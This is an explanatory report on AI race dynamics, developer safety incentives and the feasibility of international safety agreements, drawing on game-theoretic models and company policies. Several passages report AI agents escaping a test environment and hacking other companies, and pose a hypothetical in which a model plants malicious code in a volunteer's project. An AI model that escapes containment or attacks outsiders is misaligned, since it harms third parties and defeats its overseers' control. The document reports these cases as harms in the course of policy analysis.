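# Feasibility of International AI Safety Agreements Given Competitive Incentives

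## Safety costs, shared risks and the choice between restraint and racing

In an international AI safety agreement, two or more states accept common rules meant to make advanced AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. These rules can range from a telephone line for reporting accidents to a halt on training stronger systems. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. A developer is a company or state laboratory that trains advanced AI models.

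The idea gained support inside the industry during 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This pressure arises because a company often has to give something up for safety, while others, including its rivals, share the benefit.

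### What safety costs

A developer that holds a model back until testers have finished, or releases it to a few users first, earns revenue later and gives competitors more time. For this reason, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat safety as a tax on capability. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) hold that a developer that ignores safety can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) faster and more easily. AGI here means a system at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks.

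The other large cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research. In Gan's reference case, customers get 45 per cent, capability research 50 and safety research 5. Moving compute from customers to safety reduces service but doesn't delay stronger models. Moving it from capability research slows progress, though less than in proportion. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so halving the capability research share cuts the pace by about 29 per cent at a given date and level of capability.

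Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how the share of compute spent on capability research affects the time between a system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. That period lasts 18 months with half of all compute in capability research and 22.1 months with a quarter. These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements, but they show why developers care about the delay. About four months is a large part of a six-month lead, which is the gap Gan (2026) assumes between the leading country and its follower in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

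The safety cost is the time, money or capability that a developer gives up to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. This cost is sometimes zero. A coding assistant that deletes its user's files is unsafe and unsaleable, so fixing it also makes a better product. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), acknowledges that minor accidents might also reduce the advantage of going fast by provoking a public backlash that stalls development. The trade-off between safety and speed becomes significant once a product works well enough to sell, because further safety work then guards against failures that customers rarely see or that harm somebody else.

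Legitimate safety research can also advance capability, as Gan notes. This complicates agreements because outsiders have trouble telling safety work from capability work.

### Who bears the harm

Some accidents hurt mainly the developer. A failed training run wastes the developer's money, and an unreliable product drives away its customers. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to prevent such failures, which matter little to its rivals.

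Other accidents hurt outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reported that the incident also forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, so OpenAI bore part of the cost. The hacked companies bore some of it too, although they had not chosen to run the test. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality.

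Loss of control occurs when AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Roussel and colleagues describe it as a public cost because it threatens both the developer and its rival. A state that fears this outcome has a direct stake in how carefully its rival works, which it does not have when the rival merely wastes money on a failed training run. But a developer that speeds up still gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier and bears only part of the added danger, a gap that Gan calls the hazard externality. It does not take into account what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

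### Restraint or racing

Restraint means slowing or stopping work on more capable AI while safety research continues. AI systems already in use can still fail during this time, but in Gan's model the danger they pose falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Racing means continuing to develop more capable AI without slowing down. If two parties, A and B, each choose restraint or racing, there are four possible outcomes.

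| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | Danger is lowest. Safety research gains time, and the gap between A and B stays where it was. | B pulls ahead. A loses ground and remains exposed to the danger from B's systems. |
| **A races** | A pulls ahead. B loses ground and remains exposed to the danger from A's systems. | Neither is sure of the lead, both pay for development at full speed, and danger is as high as it gets. |

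If the two have an agreement and one of them advances in secret while the other keeps to it, that is a breakout.

The game the two sides are playing depends on how each ranks the four outcomes. In the first possible game, which game theorists call Harmony, the danger is so great, or the prize so small, that restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does. An agreement is then easy to reach but hardly needed.

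In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. If the other holds back, a side can win by racing, and if the other races, it must race too or fall behind. So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

The stag hunt, also called the trust game, is named after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit alone. In an AI race with this structure, both sides like mutual restraint best. Each restrains itself if it is sure the other will, and races if it expects the other to race.

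A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. It need not be a good outcome. Mutual restraint is the only equilibrium in Harmony, and mutual racing is the only one in a prisoner's dilemma played once. The trust game has both. In a trust game, credible assurance is enough to sustain restraint, because a state that knows its rival is holding back has no reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance makes racing safer and no less tempting, so an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance by making a breakout likely to fail.

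### Why a common danger does not settle the matter

A state deciding whether to race weighs the danger that its own racing would add. If its rival is racing anyway, that added danger may be very small, so restraint may not be the rational choice even when the danger threatens both sides.

In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and assume that if either accelerates, both suffer the same expected harm from risky AGI. If the rival accelerates, a country suffers that harm whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate too and improve its odds of arriving first. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating causes the harm, so the choice depends on whether the harm exceeds the expected gain, which is the improvement in the odds multiplied by the difference between the first and second prizes. The game is a prisoner's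 dilemma if the gain is larger and a trust game if the harm is larger. Harmony cannot arise in this model however great the harm, because one racer is enough to cause all of it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer made catastrophe more likely.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives rough estimates of how likely doom must be before the race becomes a trust game. It scores the outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as zero, and assumes that a side that builds it alone either wins or brings about doom. If doom is as bad as victory is good, building alone is better than nobody building until the chance of doom reaches 50 per cent. If doom is nine times as bad, that threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent. Two governments could therefore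 accept the same estimate of the danger and still be playing different games, because they put different values on winning.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result with a different model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety improves at a steady rate that neither controls. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The equilibrium depends on the size of this shared risk. If it is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At middling levels, racing and pacing (their word for restraint) are both equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is.

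A player's time horizon also matters. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice gives a player a higher payoff in every round, and two unsafe players do better in any one round than two safe ones. But risk builds up over the race, and once its maximum exceeds about 13 per cent, two players who always choose safety do better overall. A government that plans one budget at a time might see no dilemma, because racing looks better for both sides in the short term.

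The literature disagrees about whether states face a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) conclude that it is a trust game, since a race would be extremely dangerous even for the winner. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma in which rivals cut safety towards the minimum. That result depends largely on the paper's assumption that a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, with no term for catastrophe. The quantity in dispute is the value of strategic control, meaning what a state gains from leading its rival in AI, apart from what it gains from surviving and prospering. Nobody has measured this value, and Gan says that no evidence guides the figure he uses.

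Roussel and colleagues find a range of cases in which the leader prefers to pause because it fears catastrophe and is fairly confident of winning anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

### From a hotline to a full pause

So far "restraint" has stood for one thing, but states can agree to much less than a halt, and the game may differ with what they agree to. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios drawn from game theory, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. From weakest to strongest, the main candidates are these:

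1. An incident hotline. Each side promises to warn the other quickly about a serious accident or a system that has escaped control. This costs almost no speed, though it may cost some embarrassment.
2. Shared testing practice. Both sides run similar checks for dangerous abilities before release. Development can go on as fast as before. Six American companies accepted an arrangement of roughly this sort at home in September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits and, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.
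3. Limits on particular uses, such as autonomous weapons. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* favours controlling the most dangerous uses over stopping AI, on the ground that nobody can uninvent knowledge once it has spread. Such limits can be as tempting to break as any other: one prisoner's dilemma in *GT-HarmBench* concerns a defence minister whose country already flies prototype autonomous strike drones and is negotiating limits on such weapons with its main rival.
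4. Limits on training. These might cap the compute that goes into capability research, restrict the models that developers use to do the research, or set a ceiling on estimated risk per month. Work on stronger models continues, but more slowly.
5. A full pause in capability research. The parties still have to decide what they are freezing. *AI Breakout Time*, another LessWrong essay, notes that a pause could hold each company at its present level or let laggards draw level with the leader and stop there. The first version preserves the leader's advantage and the second gives it away, so the choice is likely to be a large part of the negotiation.

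A stronger agreement can generally remove more danger. It also increases what each party loses if it complies while the other cheats, so each will want to see more of the other's data centres.

### What "feasible" means

An agreement is feasible if the parties would sign it, could verify compliance and would keep complying. Rivals have met these conditions before, for example in nuclear arms control, so they can be met in principle. But an agreement can meet one condition and fail another.

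States sign agreements voluntarily, so each must expect to do better with the agreement than without it. Roussel and colleagues treat this self-interest as necessary for a moratorium but leave open whether it is sufficient, since states might lack the means to verify each other's compliance. Verification must work without costing more money or revealing more secrets than either party will accept.

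Monitoring can detect cheating without deterring it. As Gan observes, a country whose secret advance is exposed can still be better off than if it had complied. No court or police force has the authority over the United States and China to take away that gain. They therefore need a self-enforcing agreement, one that each prefers to keep without outside enforcement, even as the technology changes.

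A feasible agreement may still be insufficient. A hotline, for example, might pass all of these tests without slowing AI development in either country.

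## Why one developer pays for safety in its own data centres

A company that sets safety rules for its own data centres meets the conditions for a feasible agreement without negotiating. It wants the rules because an accident would cost it money, and it can both check whether its staff follow them and enforce them. Rival states would have to create the incentive, the monitoring and the enforcement by treaty. The single-company case therefore shows how much safety developers provide without an agreement and the limits of what they provide.

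### Losses, records and the power to stop

The owner bears most of the immediate loss from a failure in its own data centre, such as wiped research code or a leaked model. Expected harm to customers also lowers the price it can charge. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer that decides how far to go beyond existing technology. The further it goes, the more uncertain the side effects are. Households subtract the harm they expect to suffer themselves from what they are willing to pay. The developer charges the most they will pay, so each dollar of expected harm to a user reduces its revenue by a dollar. Harm to people who don't use the product does not affect the price, so the developer bears it only as a member of the public.

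The owner also knows where all its data centres are, and it can record which jobs run there, who starts them and what the systems do. It can read those records without asking permission or exposing its secrets to a rival, whereas a state that admitted foreign inspectors might expose its own. The owner can use the records to trace the cause of a near miss, though even a complete record doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it.

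Finally, an executive can stop their company's training run the same day they see a danger, without first persuading another company that it is real. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, for example, OpenAI paused its model training.

The power to stop also gives the developer a reason to pay for testing. In the model, the developer can first release its product to a small group, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing, and then decide whether to sell it to everyone. They prove that the test raises the developer's expected later gain. Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless and earn $10bn or to be harmful and lose $10bn. A developer that releases it untested makes nothing on average. If a test reveals in advance whether the product is harmful, the developer can sell it only if it is harmless, and makes $5bn on average. The proof requires that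 the test could lead to either decision, because a developer that would make the same decision whatever the result gains nothing by testing.

A developer has selfish reasons to look for safety problems in its own data centres. But it judges the problems it finds by what it could lose itself, which can be much less than what everyone could lose in total.

### A toy example

The numbers here are invented and show only how the incentive works. A developer that spends nothing on safety faces a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident. If it spends x billion dollars, the chance falls to 0.1·e^(−0.5x), where e is about 2.718. Each extra billion removes about 39 per cent of whatever risk remains. The owner would lose L billion dollars in an accident, and it chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

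x + L × 0.1·e^(−0.5x)

The first term is the safety bill and the second is the expected loss.

An owner that can lose $100bn has an expected loss of $10bn if it spends nothing on safety. The first billion it spends cuts the accident risk to 6.1 per cent and saves $3.9bn in expected losses. The second billion saves $2.4bn and the third $1.4bn, but a fourth would save only $0.9bn, less than it costs. The owner therefore stops partway through the fourth billion, when one more dollar of safety saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative of spending plus expected loss to zero gives the best level of spending for any L, x = 2·ln(0.05L). For L = 100, the owner spends about $3.2bn and accepts a 2 per cent risk. Its spending and remaining expected loss total $5.2bn, roughly half the $10bn it would expect to lose with no safety spending.

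This owner has a financial reason to invest in safety even without a law or treaty. Cutting the risk of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100m to it, so a measure that costs $10m pays for itself if it lowers the risk by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. A developer will adopt such measures whatever its rivals do, which makes this a small case of Harmony, the game in which restraint is every player's best choice. A treaty requiring them would change little, except perhaps at a firm that had miscalculated their value.

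Now suppose the accident would cost the world $5,000bn, including the owner's $100bn. An owner that counted the full loss would spend about $11bn and reduce the risk to 0.04 per cent. The table gives the results for several levels of loss. The last column is the accepted risk multiplied by the full $5,000bn.

| Loss the owner counts | Safety spending | Accident risk accepted | Expected harm to everyone |
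|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | nothing | 10% | $500bn |
| $100bn | $3.2bn | 2% | $100bn |
| $800bn | $7.4bn | 0.25% | $12.5bn |
| $5,000bn | $11.0bn | 0.04% | $2bn |

Moving from the second row to the last costs $7.8bn and reduces expected harm by $98bn. That is well worth it for the world, but not for the owner, whose own expected loss would fall by just under $2bn. The role of regulation or an international agreement is to get the owner to buy the additional safety that everyone together would want but that it wouldn't buy on its own.

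In the first row, an owner with $20bn or less to lose spends nothing on safety, because even the first dollar it spent would save it no more than a dollar. On these assumptions, a small company with a powerful model is more dangerous than a large one with the same model, because it has less to lose.

How far this applies to real developers depends on how much safety spending reduces risk, which nobody knows. Spending might do little until researchers make a breakthrough and a great deal afterwards. The example also counts only money, but safety work takes time too, and delay hurts a developer more when a competitor is close behind.

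### A firm can lose only what it has

The owner would count $100bn rather than $5,000bn because most companies have limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose only what they put in. Victims can claim the firm's assets, but nothing beyond them. A firm worth $100bn would therefore go bankrupt whether an accident did $100bn of damage or fifty times as much, and its shareholders would lose the same amount.

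*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a hypothetical case from the AI policy writer Dean Ball. Somebody uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800bn. Even if the courts took the whole company, its value would cover only 16 per cent of the harm.

In the toy example, the owner becomes more careful as the company grows, because it has more to lose. Each time the amount it can lose doubles, the company spends another $1.4bn on safety and halves the risk it accepts. But a company that has doubled in value has probably also put its models into many more hands, so the harm they could do may have grown as fast as the assets available to cover it.

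Economists usually propose correcting an externality with a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm the decision-maker imposes on others. A government could collect it after an accident, when the damage is known. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this works if developers and the rest of society have the same expectations and developers can pay in full. It fails under limited liability, because a developer ignores any damage above the cap on what it must pay.

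Charging for the expected harm in advance avoids the cap, because the firm pays while it still has money. But someone has to estimate that harm, and the regulator would need to know what the developer itself believes. The developer has a reason to hide its beliefs and feign pessimism, presumably because a firm that already fears the harm needs less incentive to be careful. Guerreiro and colleagues consider both taxes too complicated to use in practice. They turn instead to a mixture of beta testing and regulatory approval, and accept that developers may still choose the wrong level of innovation. All of these remedies depend on a government with authority over the developer.

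### Who decides inside the company

The owner in the toy example is a single decision-maker with one balance sheet, but in a real company the decision belongs to people whose stakes differ from the shareholders' and from one another's. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a month of extra testing would cut the chance of ruin by one percentage point. That is worth $1bn to shareholders with $100bn at risk, but only $200,000 to a manager with $20m in shares. If the delay would cost her a $1m bonus for launching on time, she has a personal reason to skip the testing. The board can rewrite her contract so that she cares as much as the shareholders do, but it has no reason to make her care about the other $4,900bn.

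Staff can also be more cautious than the firm that employs them. Engineers own shares, but some also think that their lives and families are in danger. The employees behind the July petition asked for something that could slow their own employers down. Managers who need those engineers can't ignore them completely, so a worried workforce may push safety spending above the level that profit alone would justify, though nobody knows by how much.

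Optimism about its own work can also weaken a developer's incentive to pay for safety. The owner in the toy model knows that the risk starts at 10 per cent. If it instead believed the figure was 5 per cent, it would spend $1.8bn and think it had cut the risk to 2 per cent, when the true figure was 4. If it believed the risk started at 1 per cent, it would expect to lose only $1bn and the first dollar spent on safety to save just 50 cents, so it would spend nothing and the true risk would stay at 10 per cent. Underestimating the risk by a factor of ten removes the whole incentive, even though this owner is perfectly rational and pays for its own accidents.

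Experts disagree so widely about AI's risks that errors of this size are easy to imagine. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has voiced serious concern about AI's effects on society, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks the benefits far outweigh the risks. People who believe a technology is safe are also more likely to found a company that builds it, and to stay when others leave, so the average opinion inside a developer may well be more optimistic than outside it.

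A tax or a rule can correct an owner who understands the danger but ignores the part that falls on others. An optimistic owner who expects no damage needs evidence instead, and the threat of having to pay for damage afterwards will hardly move them.

### Do developers already bear the downside?

So far we have assumed that the owner's shareholders and managers survive the accident and can do something else afterwards. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. Does a developer facing that risk already have the right incentives?

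Matthew Barnett and Carl Shulman, two researchers who write about the future of AI, argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025. They were responding to Sharpe (2025). *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* argues that nobody should build AGI until people are far more confident it is safe. Sharpe described the race as a coordination problem in which everyone might privately want caution but nobody wants to go first.

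Barnett disputed this in the opening comment. He started from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which society weighs faster growth against a one-off chance of extinction and stops when the risk is no longer worth taking. In the model, no party can collect the gains while leaving only others to face extinction. Barnett thought this described the real situation fairly well. A factory can dump its waste on people downstream, but an AI company can't confine extinction to others, because its founders, staff and investors would die too. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also spread well beyond the first company to develop the technology. He concluded that if companies hurry anyway, they do so because they estimate the risk differently or care more about growth, which is an ordinary disagreement about facts and values.

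Shulman answered, in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, that the gains are much less evenly spread than this. Some company leaders fear what a rival would do with AGI, and he gave the example of Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI out of concern about Google. Companies also need to survive commercially, and one whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50 per cent. Shulman summed up the resulting attitude as "if AI wipes out humanity I'm just as dead either way", combined with the belief that only those who move fast get the power or the profit.

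Suppose that getting there first would raise the value a founder places on his own future by 5 per cent. He comes out ahead as long as the attempt adds less than about a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A bystander whose future would improve by half a per cent should accept a risk of only about half a per cent. Both would die in the catastrophe, but the founder is still willing to run ten times the risk. Barnett's conclusion therefore holds only if developers share the upside about as widely as the downside.

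Barnett replied that Musk was unusual. He thought executives such as Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were conventional managers who want profit and market share, not the kind of domination that might justify a large gamble with their own lives. Shulman conceded that many heads of large technology companies see the matter purely as business, and he thought they didn't really believe in AGI. His claim was about the leaders who do. He thought most of them would like to take a year or two for safety testing when they got close to AGI, but that competition stops them. He added that he didn't want a permanent ban, and that hardly anyone else in the debate did either.

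In his last reply, Barnett agreed that being slightly ahead can decide whether a company goes bankrupt or makes a fortune, and that developers may take more risk because of it. He doubted that this effect was large enough to make the best pace for society meaningfully slower than the actual one. He argued that if AI companies really wanted everyone to slow down and felt trapped, they would be lobbying for an international slowdown while developing AI as fast as they could in the meantime, and as far as he knew, they were not lobbying for one.

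The evidence since then is mixed. In the July 2026 petition, employees asked for roughly what Barnett was looking for, but that isn't lobbying by their employers. The September accord doesn't limit the speed of development, as one would expect from firms that don't much want to slow down.

Shulman has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether a developer's incentives match everyone else's. His argument requires only that being first brings a private reward, which Barnett accepts. Barnett's doubts are about how much the world would gain from going slower. If the danger is small, or the benefits of AI are as large as Barnett thinks, the mismatch could be real and still not justify a treaty.

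His argument also works only for disasters that would harm the developer itself. The cyberattack Ball imagines would ruin a great many people, but Anthropic's executives would survive it. The argument doesn't cover smaller harms either, since they may not noticeably reduce the company's revenue.

### When a test reaches outsiders

Smaller harms can affect people who have no part in the work, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents hacked other companies. Suppose a government institute, rather than the developer, tests a company's model with internet access, and the model submits malicious code to a volunteer's software project. The volunteer spots the code before it does any damage.

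Here, no one party has all the advantages of the single owner. The company built the model, the institute runs the test, and the target is a volunteer who has agreed to nothing, cannot see the records and cannot stop the test. Because there is no damage, there is also little to sue over, so a developer that looked only at its legal bills would have almost no reason to care.

The company might still act, because its customers would not want a model behaving this way on their behalf. Concern for its reputation can make a developer take harm seriously even when no court would hold it liable. But this works only for incidents that become public, and a developer that expects to lose customers over an incident has a reason not to disclose it.

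## Rival developers under one government

Companies under one government face much of the same rivalry as states, but they have an authority above them. A developer can inspect and halt work only in its own data centres, while the government can do so in its rivals' too, if the law allows it.

### Why rivals cut corners

Much of the research on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and only its AI matters. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

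A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A rival's success is therefore as bad as a disaster when e is 1, while a team with e at 0 doesn't care which team succeeds.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. The reduction also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain, εse/µ, equals the loss, ε/n. This gives

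s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if µ is at least en. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts, while a little extra speed helps it as much as before. With µ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If enmity falls by half, two teams take no risk at all, but five still run a risk of 60 per cent.

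Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the model's formulas to a race with e = 1 and µ = 2, where the largest possible difference in skill matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

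A team that knows it is weak also knows that it must cut safety to win. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must accept a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the share of a safe outcome's value that the runner-up loses when its rival wins. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, that level is 0.2, and the leader runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

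However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which publishing capabilities, rather than keeping them secret, usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

In *Racing to the precipice*, adding teams can also make the race safer if skill matters much more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. When the importance of skill (µ) is 10 and the enmity between teams (e) is 1, the risk of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

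### Does a third competitor help?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead assumes that every player develops its own version of the technology, and that the least restricted version determines the chance of a catastrophe, which hits everyone. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its version. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions make a player's version stronger.

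A player with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival gains nothing from them, because the rival's restrictions already determine the level of danger. The more careful player can loosen its own restrictions to match without adding risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. All players therefore end up with the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe far more than others. How tight those restrictions are depends only on the player that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe.

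Polborn works through an example in which the risk of catastrophe rises linearly as restrictions loosen. Three players each value the prize at a hundredth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and a version 10 per cent less restricted than a single rival's has odds of about 1.3 to 1 of beating it. Under these assumptions, his equation gives a catastrophe risk of 0.7 per cent. If one player instead values the prize at a tenth of that loss, the risk rises to 6 per cent, although the other two are as cautious as before.

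In this model, once there are at least two competitors, adding more reduces the danger. If the most reckless player values the prize at a tenth, the risk is 6.7 per cent with two players, 4.5 per cent with five and 2.6 per cent with ten. If a 10 per cent edge instead gives odds of about 17 to 1, the risks rise to 42, 32 and 21 per cent. The risk falls as players are added because a small loosening of safety is less likely to win the prize against nine rivals than against one, while dying in a catastrophe is equally bad for a player however many others die too.

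This result holds only if newcomers are no more reckless than the existing players. Two players who value the prize at a hundredth run a combined risk of 0.7 per cent. Adding a third who values it at a tenth raises the risk to 6 per cent, so one reckless entrant can outweigh the benefit of greater numbers. These figures are also for the safest equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for every player to drop all restrictions, since nobody gains by being the only careful one.

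*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper that Polborn co-wrote, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, more of it goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do the firm itself more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

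In this model, adding competitors does not make a race less dangerous, but some other conditions do. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer. A firm that credibly commits to more safety can lead its rivals to slow down as well.

Gan also finds that the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of labs. In his scenario, two racing labs put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research, three put in 50 per cent, and four put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. He assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays constant as more labs join, so each lab contributes a smaller share of it. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may do less capability research as their number grows,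 but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five labs.

| Model | Source of the disaster | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's system only | More danger, except where skill matters most and teams know only their own capability |
| Polborn | The least restricted product | Less danger beyond two players, if newcomers are no more reckless |
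| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | AGI developed with too little safety work | More danger when firms share a fixed pool of resources |
| Gan | Any lab's system, with the risks adding up | More danger in the cases he calculates |

Today's leading developers all have systems in use, and any of them could have a serious accident. This counts against assuming that only the winner matters, and against Polborn's assumption that ten equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one. If accidents happen partly by bad luck, each extra developer adds another chance of one. More rivals therefore probably mean more danger, though none of these models is based on measurements of real companies.

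### What companies promise

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

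Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic warns that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which is very close to Polborn's result.

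Three of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could either replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
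- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the race models predict the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it makes no promise. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which case it is in.

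OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions limit how far one firm's low standards can spread, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

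Companies sometimes hold back on their own. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a company can pause releases without slowing development. Rivals can see that a product hasn't been released, but not how fast the company's internal systems are improving. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting rivals observe a firm's internal progress only after a delay. They also assume that progress creates risk only once the firm deploys it, which may be too optimistic, since OpenAI's agents caused damage during a test in July.

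The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some capability altogether when it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

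Moonshot doesn't seem to have lost its competitive position through this sacrifice. It published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, on 4 November. A month later the model led its open-weight competitors on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A developer loses little by giving up a dangerous skill that few paying customers want, but it would lose much more by slowing all of its development.

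### What a government can change

A law can bind competitors that would ignore a voluntary promise. In Gan's scenario, three racing labs face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one of them cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. If all three make the same cut, the risk falls to 6 per cent. One lab acting alone therefore achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would. The reduction could be even smaller in other markets, because rivals may speed up when commercial leadership is worth little compared with the rest of their business.

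That common rule is close to a full pause, since it stretches an 18-month transition to 69 months. If the government allows a delay of at most a year, the best common rule still leaves a risk of 47 per cent.

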